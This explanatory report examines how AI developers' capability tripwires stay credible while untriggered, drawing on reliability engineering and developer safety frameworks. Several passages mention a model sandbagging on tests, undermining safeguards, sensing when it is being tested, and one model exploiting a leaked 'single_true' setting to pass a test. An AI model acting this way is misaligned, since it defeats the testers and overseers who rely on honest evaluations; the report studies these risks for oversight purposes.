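# Keeping AI capability tripwires credible while they go untriggered

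## What capability tripwires are and which remain uncrossed

A capability tripwire is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer names in advance and must act on if a model reaches it. One example is the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer may have to add a safeguard (a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter against misuse or tighter protection of the model's files), delay a release, or halt development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published policies of this kind in 2023 and 2024.

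A tripwire can lie dormant for years, meaning it is in force but has not been triggered. Staff test each new model, the results fall below the threshold, and nobody has to carry out the promised response. In the meantime, the tests may stop measuring what they once measured, the people who wrote the plan may leave, and the company may find reasons to rewrite it. Vaccine stockpiles and missile crews on alert present the same problem, because they have to work in an emergency that may never come, and routine operation gives little sign of whether they would.

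### The if-then commitment

A capability tripwire is the "if" half of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated AI capability appears, and to delay the model if the step is not ready in time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Karnofsky worked through one case at length: a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons well enough to give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. A developer may offer this model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can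 retrain the model to remove its refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

The approach appealed partly because people who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive could sign the same document. Someone who expected them within a year could expect safeguards by then, while someone who thought they would never arrive was agreeing to little more than a programme of tests.

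The hard part is testing whether a model has crossed a tripwire. Ideally, researchers would give determined amateurs some equipment and the model, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can run a version with a harmless pathogen, but it is slow and expensive, and in 2024 developers mostly used sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those questions is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well is only weak evidence that a model has crossed it, since answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky proposed leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when the tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

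*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed setting tripwires only where the possible damage runs to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and the safeguards take long preparation. If an easy fix exists, a developer can simply apply it and needs no elaborate commitment. The paper offered six candidates: two concerning chemical and biological weapons, two concerning cyberattacks, one on mass persuasion and one on AI that automates AI research. It also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, as a backstop for when models pass all the easier ones. Karnofsky noted that companies had, at the time, published their own tripwires with little explanation of how they had chosen them.

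### How three companies drew their lines

A threshold is the written definition of the level at which a tripwire is crossed. OpenAI published its first set in December 2023 and a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. Under the second version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It may not release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and the safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In all three areas, OpenAI must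 "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. OpenAI's ratings in November still used the High and Critical levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A model that crossed a capability threshold moved up a level, and each level carried stricter rules on security and deployment. ASL-3, the first demanding level, called for strong barriers to misuse and for security good enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment or development if it could not comply.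 In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into one for full automation of entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it now mainly commits the company to publishing documents. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The new policy still has thresholds. The one for AI research, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026, concerns AI that doubles the overall pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would happen in one year.

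Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework called its tripwires Critical Capability Levels. One of them described a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. The framework listed possible security and deployment measures, but Google would decide case by case which ones applied to each level, whereas the other two companies' policies fixed this in advance. If a model reached the warning line before the measures were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. That second option leaves a good deal open, and outsiders have much less to check when a company picks its response afterwards than when it has named the response in advance.

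### Detection, decision, response

Each of these promises works only if the tests register the crossing (detection), someone with authority then declares it (decision), and the promised safeguards then go into effect (response). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, evaluation teams handle detection. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

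The chain fails if any one link fails. Even perfect tests and excellent filters achieve nothing if no executive will sign the declaration, and an executive who is willing to sign will not act on a crossing that the tests missed. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If each of the three links had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole chain would work only 73 per cent of the time.

In an October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during testing. The testers had not always let the model reason step by step or taken the best of several attempts, so a user who did those things might get more out of the model than the test had shown. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. It was probably right about models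 of that period, which were some way from the threshold, but the same omission when testing a model close to the threshold could hide a crossing.

The second link is weak because the people who make the final decision at OpenAI are also responsible for the company's products and revenue, and they will probably have to decide just before a launch. The April 2025 text does not require them to follow the advisory group's advice.

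The model itself could also make a tripwire fail. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, would prevent developers from detecting that it had crossed the tripwire. A model that could undermine safeguards would make the response ineffective. OpenAI's framework lists both abilities as subjects for research.

### Readiness and credibility

A dormant tripwire's readiness is easy to confuse with its credibility. Readiness means the three links would work if a model crossed the threshold tomorrow, while credibility means outsiders and the company's own staff believe the company would keep its promise.

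A commitment can be credible before the safeguards it requires are ready. In October 2024, thirteen months after making its ASL-3 commitment, Anthropic was still building the required deployment safeguards and had published only non-binding descriptions of its plans for them. It had said earlier that several teams needed to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard in time. Trust in Anthropic may have been well placed, but if a model had crossed the capability threshold that month, the commitment would have led to a pause, without working protection in place.

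Conversely, a company may have good tests, practised staff and strong filters, and still give outsiders no reason to think it will use them when a rival is about to launch. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where its policy does not require it. The ability to pause is a kind of readiness, but it gives outsiders very little to rely on because the company is equally free to carry on.

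A company's ability to act on a tripwire and the credibility of its promise to do so need different evidence. A rehearsal can show that engineers are able to switch on a safeguard within a day, but not that the board would accept the lost revenue. A legal duty may persuade people that the company will act, even if nobody has ever tested the filters under attack. Credibility affects readiness mostly through the staff, since an engineer who thinks the promise is for show has little reason to keep its tests rigorous. Credibility also matters outside the company. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as trial versions of regulation, which they can hardly do if legislators take them for publicity.

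### Where the thresholds stood in December 2026

Companies have more often reported that they could no longer rule out a crossing than that they had confirmed one. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established that Claude Opus 4 required it. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. It reported the firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). This pattern is to be expected when tests are easier than the real task. Such tests can reassure while models fail them, but a pass doesn't show that a model can do the real task, so someone has to make a judgement.

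The table lists the main thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic and the first model each company rated as reaching each threshold or treated as if it had.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | First published | Crossed, or treated as crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Help a novice create a known threat | December 2023 | July 2025 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole making of a threat unaided | December 2023 | **Uncrossed** (GPT-6.2 Astra rated High, November 2026) |
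| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | December 2023 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | December 2023 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | April 2025 | November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
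| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | April 2025 | **Uncrossed** (GPT-6.2 Astra rated High, November 2026) |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 weapons threshold | Substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe | September 2023 | May 2025, as a precaution (Claude Opus 4) |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate entry-level AI research work | March 2025, as a separate level | **Uncrossed** as of 10 February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6); policy rewritten two weeks later |

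The wording of the levels has changed since their first-published dates. OpenAI's 2023 weapons category also covered nuclear and radiological threats, which the 2025 version treats only as a subject for research. Self-improvement was originally part of a broader category called Model Autonomy.

Even so, ASL-3 went untriggered for twenty months, OpenAI's High level for weapons for nineteen, and the Critical level for cybersecurity for more than two and a half years. Cybersecurity capabilities then rose quickly. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a successor scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By February, OpenAI was treating a model as High for cybersecurity. A company that had let its cybersecurity plans become outdated during two years without a trigger would have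 had about six months to notice and fix them.

The crossings also carried different obligations. At High, the cybersecurity threshold requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement at High, the 2025 framework requires only the security controls. OpenAI did more than that for GPT-6.2 Astra, adding heavier monitoring and alignment checks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents closely, did not expect the extra steps to be enough when it mattered most. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as the first at that level that OpenAI is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether the company had already used an earlier one in-house.

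A missed crossing would do the most harm at the two OpenAI thresholds that remain uncrossed. For self-improvement, OpenAI gives two alternative signs of Critical: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI labels the second a lagging indicator. It registers only after the acceleration has been running for months.

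"Uncrossed" in the table means that the developer has not declared a crossing, and confidence in those judgements is declining. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating for biology but was "not so confident that they don't", partly because he worried that models recognise when someone is testing them. When Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it conceded that ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

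## How a standby safeguard fails unnoticed

Emergency generators, fire pumps and shut-off valves sit idle almost all the time. When a pump that runs all day breaks, someone notices quickly, but a fault in an idle pump stays hidden until somebody tests the pump or needs it. Engineers call this a latent failure, and they have simple mathematics for how fast such faults build up and how much testing reduces them. A dormant tripwire is also a standby system, made up partly of people, so the same mathematics gives a first idea of how quickly it can decay.

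### How readiness decays between tests

Suppose latent failures occur at a constant rate λ. In any short time dt, a device that still works has a probability λ dt of failing. Write R(t) for the probability that it works after a time t without a test. To be working at t + dt, it must be working at t and then get through the extra moment:

R(t + dt) = R(t) × (1 − λ dt)

The probability that the device still works therefore falls by the same proportion in each equal period, which gives R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and e is about 2.718. *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), by Jussi Vaurio and Dominic Sciaudone of Argonne National Laboratory, an American research centre, derives this formula. The probability that the device has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. At a rate of 0.1 a year, for example, it is 9.5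 per cent after one year.

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal latent failures. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, staff run a proof test at every interval T, the test reveals every fault, and staff repair faults at once. The probability of a hidden fault is then zero just after a test and rises almost linearly to about λT just before the next one. Its average, about λT/2, is the average unavailability, the fraction of time the device would fail if needed. This approximation holds only when λT is small; the exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

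In an illustration with invented numbers, each of a tripwire's three links (detection, decision and response) develops latent failures at a rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. The chain works only if all three links work, so the rates add up to 1.5 a year. After three years without a test, each link still has a better than one-in-five chance of working, but the chance that the whole chain works is e^(−4.5), or about 0.01. If staff test all three links completely once a year, that chance averages 0.52. With quarterly tests, it averages 0.83. Nobody has measured these failure rates for an AI developer, so the figures don't show how ready any particular company is.

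Industrial safety rules use this calculation. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions that depend on electrical and electronic equipment by how reliable they must be. For a rarely needed function, the average probability of failure on demand must be below 1 in 10 at the lowest grade and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. The operator must test often enough to meet the target. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide by the consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes a clause to that effect from IEC 61511, the companion standard for the process industry. With quarterly tests, the illustrative chain would fail on about 17 per cent of demands, which is too often for even the lowest grade. To meet that grade, it would need a complete test roughly every seven weeks.

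### Faults that a test cannot reveal

These figures all assume a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that this means the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every dangerous hidden fault and introduces none, and repair leaves the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough to use.

Coverage is the share of possible latent failures that a test can reveal. If coverage is C, faults that the test can reveal arise at a rate of Cλ, and each test finds those that have arisen since the last one. Faults outside its coverage arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ and accumulate undetected until a full overhaul or a real emergency exposes them.

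Suppose the quarterly tests of the illustrative chain can reveal only four-fifths of its faults. The faults they can reveal arise at 1.2 a year, and on average the chain is free of them 86 per cent of the time. The faults they miss arise at 0.3 a year, so the chance of having none after three years is e^(−0.9), or 0.41. The chance that the chain works is then about 0.35 (0.86 × 0.41), compared with 0.83 if the tests could reveal every fault. Even right after a clean twelfth round of tests, the chance is only 0.41, and running the same tests every week would not raise it.

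*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies the same reasoning to a valve that must close in an emergency. In its invented case, the valve develops faults at a rate of 0.016 a year and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the valve would fail 3.2 per cent of the times it was needed. Operators can also move the valve part of the way every three months while the plant runs, which reveals a stuck valve but not one that fails to close fully. This partial test cuts the failure rate to 1.5 per cent. Testing every hour instead would cut the rate only to 1.4 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the partial test cannot reveal.

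Much of the testing behind a capability tripwire is partial, meaning that it can reveal only some of the possible faults. Engineers may run thousands of automated attacks against a misuse filter every night while nobody checks whether the executive on call has the authority to delay a launch. Rausand and Lundteigen split the coverage of a partial test into two factors: whether the test can reveal a fault, and whether staff can trust the result. The elicitation gaps that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 affected the second factor. Measuring the coverage of a capability test requires a case already known to deserve an alarm, and testing people and decisions requires some form of rehearsal.

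### What testing costs

If tests cost nothing, the best policy would be to test all the time, and the Argonne National Laboratory derivation gives an optimal interval of zero in that case. Real tests often take equipment out of service. If each test does so for a time τ, the share of time lost to testing is about τ/T, which falls as the interval grows, while the share lost to latent failures is λT/2, which rises. Their sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

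λ/2 − τ/T² = 0, so T = √(2τ/λ)

For the illustrative chain, with a combined failure rate of 1.5 a year and two days out of service per test, the best test interval is about a month. Even on that schedule, testing and latent failures each make the chain unavailable a little over 6 per cent of the time, or about an eighth of the time in total.

In an MIT lecture, *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, Golay (2005) calculated how often a standby device would be unavailable if it developed a fault every 10,000 hours on average and was tested after every 1,000 hours of standby. Undetected faults alone would make it unavailable 5 per cent of the time. Allowing 25 hours for each test and an occasional 60-hour repair raises this to 7 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance of a fault that the test doesn't check for raises it to almost 9 per cent. Testing can also wear out parts and use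 up fuel, and staff sometimes take the wrong component out of service or put the right one back incorrectly. Golay considered such human errors typically the most important factor.

For an AI developer, τ varies widely between tests. Engineers can attack a copy of a misuse filter without touching the live one, so τ is close to zero and only money and staff time limit how often they do it. τ is substantial for an exercise that takes senior staff away from their real duties for two days, or for one that requires switching off a live safeguard. Switching off a safeguard can also create a new latent failure if nobody switches it back on.

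### Emergency diesels in American nuclear plants

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems if the outside electricity supply fails. These are probably the best-documented standby machines in the world. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), written at Idaho National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysed 242 of them from 1998 to 2022. The 234 in the plants' main emergency power systems failed to start 282 times in 105,430 attempts, or about once in 370. In 2022 they failed three times in 3,868 attempts, an average of sixteen or seventeen attempts per engine.

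On industry averages, an engine that has started still has a 0.33 per cent chance of failing to take up its load and run for the first hour, and about a 0.12 per cent chance of failing in each further hour. It is also out of service for testing, maintenance or repair 1.5 per cent of the time. For an eight-hour emergency, these figures combine to roughly a 3 per cent chance of failure, about half of which comes from the time out of service.

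The same data allow a rough estimate of how much the tests reduce the risk of failure. If every failure to start or to run through the first hour came from a fault that arose during standby, each engine would develop a fault about every twelve years. At that rate, an engine left untested for three years would have about a 22 per cent chance of failing when needed, compared with about half a per cent on the present testing schedule. The true benefit is somewhat smaller, because the strain of starting causes some of the failures. The diesels decay far more slowly than the illustrative tripwire.

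More than 95 per cent of the demands on these engines are tests, so good results might only show that the engines do well in tests. Ma looked separately at real losses of power to the equipment between 2003 and 2022. The engines started all 597 times they were needed, where industry averages predicted 1.3 failures. They failed once in 347 demands to take up load (1.1 predicted) and four times in 5,346 further hours of running (6.3 predicted). There were too few failures to detect a small difference between tests and emergencies, but enough data to detect a large one. No AI developer has comparable data, because there have been so few real tripwire crossings.

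A particular machine can still fail far more often than the industry average. Four engines made by Worthington failed 38 times, compared with the 12 failures expected from that average. Staff who discover a fault during an emergency also have difficulty fixing it in time. Ma's review classified about fourteen of every fifteen failures as unrecoverable, and the median unplanned outage lasted nearly fifteen hours.

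### Why duplicates fail together

The usual way to guard against an unreliable machine is to install two. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken and the faults are independent, both are broken only 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the faults come from a cause that disables both machines at once, such as a bad batch of fuel, that cause alone disables the pair 1 time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third or fourth machine with the same weakness would not lower that figure. The IEC 61508 formula for a duplicated system includes a separate term for common-cause failures, the shared fraction of faults (β) multiplied by the ordinary λT/2.

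Common-cause failures are rare enough that nine countries pool their nuclear records to study them. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, counted 394 such events among emergency diesels, many of them partial impairments. In 36 of them every engine in the group failed, or about one complete loss for every 200 years that a group stood ready. Across all types of equipment, human actions in design or operation were the main causes of complete losses, and manufacturing defects mattered less. Staff maintain every duplicate machine by the same procedure, and often the same people do all the work, so they repeat any mistake in the procedure on each machine.

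Fixing the last shared fault gives limited protection against the next. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights 2002 Update* (2003), most of the complete losses of emergency diesel generators in the United States since 1985 began in the instruments and controls, but in a different part each time. Staff most often discovered these losses through testing.

Some common-cause failures escape routine tests. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) examined 59 of them. Deficient procedures were the root cause in 58 per cent, and the analysts blamed an inadequate test interval in none. The absence of interval problems is partly due to the selection of events, all of which involved tests that were too narrow or did not exist. It still means that plants can test at sensible intervals and miss serious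 faults for years.

Staggering the tests helps a little. If staff test two identical machines alternately instead of on the same day, the average chance that both have independent faults falls by three-eighths. Using different people for the two machines may do more, because it removes one way for a single mistake to affect both. An AI developer can also have what look like two layers of protection that can fail together, as when one team writes two sets of evaluations from the same idea of what an attacker would try, or when a misuse filter and a monitor run on the same underlying model.

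### Where the analogy with machines breaks

The formulas assume that faults occur at random, at a constant rate, and independently of each other and of the emergency. None of these assumptions holds well for organisations.

A power cut does not normally damage a nuclear plant's backup diesel generators. Fukushima was an exception in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside supply and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators. With capability tripwires, the event that creates the need for the safeguard often also makes it more likely to fail. A tripwire is needed when a more capable model arrives, which tends to be just before a launch, and that model may also be able to do things the old tests never examined. A tripwire is therefore probably more likely to fail when it is needed than at an average time.

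The rate of decay also varies over time. An evaluation team may work well for two years and then lose three members in a month. Suppose the fault rate of one link starts at zero and climbs steadily to 1 a year by the end of the third year. After three untested years, that link has a 22 per cent chance of working, the same as a link with a constant rate of 0.5 a year. After the first year, however, its chance is 85 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at the constant rate. A company that checked the link after a year and found it sound could easily conclude that it needed checking less often, even though its fault rate was rising.

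Dependence between failures makes duplicates less useful, but it can make a chain more reliable. Three links that each work 90 per cent of the time form a chain that works 73 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 90 per cent if they always fail together. A single budget cut that weakens testing, decision-making and safeguards at once might therefore do less harm than three separate cuts of the same size. But it would also weaken each group's ability to notice and make up for trouble in the others. Nuclear risk analysts have difficulty with dependence between human errors too. OECD NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events*, which covers mistakes that disabled every duplicate before any emergency began, reports that analysts do not typically model many of these mistakes.

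The λT/2 formula also applies only to systems that people seldom need. HSE explains that under IEC 61508 this means no more than one demand a year and no more than two per proof test. It advises staying well below the second limit so that tests reveal faults before an emergency does. OpenAI declared three crossings in 2026, and the same advisory group and executives had to handle all of them. A real crossing now also tests that group and those executives, but any fault it exposes is already doing harm.

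The assumption that faults are repaired once found fits organisations worst. A technician who finds a flat battery in a standby generator replaces it, and the generator is ready again. Managers who find that they could not meet a commitment in time can strengthen the safeguard, but they can also rewrite the commitment so that the gap no longer counts as a fault.

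## Keeping capability tests able to detect a crossing

Detection is the most heavily used of a tripwire's three links, because developers test every major new model. Capability tests still go stale because models improve until they all get the same high score, the answers turn up in training data, and users find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Some thresholds also compare models with the tools or researchers of a particular year, and that comparison gets harder to make as time passes.

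### Saturated tests, leaked answers and weak elicitation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. If a model fails an easy test, its developer has reason to think it lacks a dangerous capability. Once every model passes, the test still produces a score, but the developer can't use it to rule that capability out.

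OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports problems with several capability tests. OpenAI had retired both benchmarks it used to assess the High level for cybersecurity because models had saturated them. In biology, Astra passed three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three as saturated. Some problems in an older test of AI research ability were impossible to solve under test conditions. This fault is more dangerous for a tripwire than saturation, because a model that solved every solvable problem would still appear to have room to improve.

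Safety training can also lower a score by making a model refuse questions. One of the biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80 per cent as a sign that a model may have reached High. Astra scored 63 per cent because it refused many of the questions. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does to get a cautious upper estimate, raised the score to 90 per cent, which is above the warning level.

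Leaked answers usually push scores up. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model can turn each one into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

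OpenAI then built a fresh set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. The leak had probably inflated the perfect score, but the ability was real.

Even the fresh set couldn't show whether Astra had reached Critical, which concerns well-defended systems in actual use. To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and supervised without helping. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. OpenAI read this mixed evidence cautiously and declared that Astra had reached Critical.

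Elicitation results go out of date. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better prompts and tools. A model that tested below a threshold in March could therefore be above it in September without any change to its weights. OpenAI promises to follow such advances and reassess its tests "as needed". However, new or changed deployments trigger testing under the framework, while the passage of time alone does not.

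### Baselines from 2021 and 2024

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Its self-improvement thresholds use the company's researchers and pace of progress in 2024 as their baseline.

Fixing the baseline year matters because if each model were compared only with the best tools already on the market, a series of small improvements could pass any danger level without any one of them counting as a significant increase.

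But a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure every year. A fair trial would need a control group that works as people did in 2021, and a novice recruited in 2026 has probably used chatbots for years. OpenAI also cannot find out how much its researchers would get done today with only the tools of 2024 unless it takes newer tools away from some of them. The expert scores behind its biology tests were also measured at a single point in time, and some came from small groups, with 19 scientists for one test and 12 for another.

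The remedy takes little effort if a company applies it during the baseline year. The company can record how long its staff take to complete typical tasks, and keep the tasks and the tools.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced its rewritten policy that February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

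*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) illustrates the delay, since its results appeared in February 2026 and described models from mid-2025. It reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with complex biology in a real laboratory. Access to the models helped participants grow cells faster and in fewer attempts. Overall, though, high scores on knowledge tests seemed to overstate the practical benefit, and participants with and without AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

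A slow study is still worth running. If an older model gave novices dangerous help, a stronger successor probably would too, but a negative finding covers only the models in the trial. Slow studies can also show how scores on quick tests relate to real ability. Under OpenAI's framework, "deep dives" serve this purpose by validating the automated tests.

### What three silent years prove

A long record without alarms can be a sign that all is well, as people tend to assume, or that the detector has failed. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence.

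Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a detector is dead, meaning it would never register a crossing. A live detector registers every crossing and gives no false alarms. Each year, if no model has yet crossed the threshold, there is a 30 per cent chance that one does. Three years pass without an alarm.

If the detector is dead, silence is certain. If it is live, silence means that no crossing happened in any of the three years, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Bayes' rule then gives:

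P(dead | silence) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.343) = 0.2 / 0.474 ≈ 0.42

The chance that the detector is broken has risen from 20 to about 42 per cent, and a fourth year without an alarm would raise it to 51 per cent. This assumes that the detector either worked or was broken from the start. If it could also have broken along the way, the chance would be higher.

If no tripwire is triggered for three years, the chance that a model crossed the threshold in that time still falls from 66 per cent to 28 per cent. But if a crossing did happen, the company missed it.

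The result depends heavily on how likely a crossing was. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, three years without a trigger would raise the probability that the detector is broken only from 20 to 21 per cent. The absence of a trigger is therefore stronger evidence of a broken detector when AI is advancing quickly, and a company can't restore confidence in the detector by waiting longer.

### When to test again

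Anthropic now publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. A developer could also schedule tests by computing power, retesting whenever the compute behind its models has grown by a fixed factor.

The compute rule and the calendar rule catch different changes. Compute can jump in a few weeks when a new data centre opens, long before the next scheduled test. The calendar rule catches improvements in elicitation that happen while compute stays the same. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning had begun to unlock new abilities with less training than before, which makes compute alone a poor guide.

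A sensible policy would require retesting at whichever limit comes first, for example six months or a fourfold increase in compute. If a company's compute grew steadily by a factor of ten each year, it would quadruple about every seven months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. The compute limit would come first if the company expanded its compute suddenly.

Results can expire faster than either limit suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI found that Astra was below its High level for self-improvement, but by November it had rated a successor as High.

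### Warning levels below the threshold

A company can also set tripwires that trigger earlier. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed tracking the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something catastrophic. Apollo wanted developers to use these skills as finer-grained tripwires and to report them to government AI safety institutes as soon as they appeared.

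If a dangerous ability requires a particular skill, a model that lacks the skill can't have the ability, so testers can rule out a crossing without testing the ability itself. But testers may be wrong about which skills are required. A model might find another way to the same result, particularly if the list of skills describes how people do the job.

The warning has to come early enough for the company to prepare. If scores rise by r points a month and the safeguards take m months to build, the warning level must be at least r × m points below the threshold. On one hacking exercise, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27 to 76 per cent in three months, or about 16 points a month. At that rate, a six-month project would have needed a warning 98 points below the threshold, which is almost the whole scale. Scores don't rise in a straight line, but some safeguards have to be under way before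 any test score reaches the warning level. OpenAI's framework commits it to start work when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but doesn't specify the score at which that happens.

Another benefit of warning levels is that models cross them fairly often, and each crossing the tests register is evidence that the tests were working at that level. A single distant threshold may provide no such evidence for years.

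### Replacing tests on a schedule

With Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biology and introduced three new ones, which it had started work on before it began testing the model. One retired test asked models to pick the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five, without telling them that each group contained exactly one. Some versions of Astra worked this out from a setting name in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". The other retired test scored DNA designs against the predictions of a second AI system, so a model could have done well by copying that system's mistakes.

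The three new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. OpenAI ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the retired tests one last time. This is good practice, because a company that drops the old test on the day it adopts the new one cannot compare results from the two tests.

The pass marks are less well supported than the data. OpenAI admitted that they were hard to set, and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all the pass marks. A company that writes a new test and chooses its pass mark could unintentionally set the mark too high, so the reasons for each mark are worth publishing along with the score.

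A new test can also become too easy almost immediately. OpenAI added a benchmark of 262 reverse-engineering problems, built from privately written programs to prevent leaks. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of them when allowed four attempts at each. A fixed replacement date would have been too late. It makes more sense to replace a test when the best model reaches an agreed score well short of full marks, and to have the next test ready by then.

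### Hiding abilities for testers to find

All these measures rely on testers finding a dangerous ability if the model has one. The direct way to check whether they would is a known-positive test, in which they examine a model known to have the ability.

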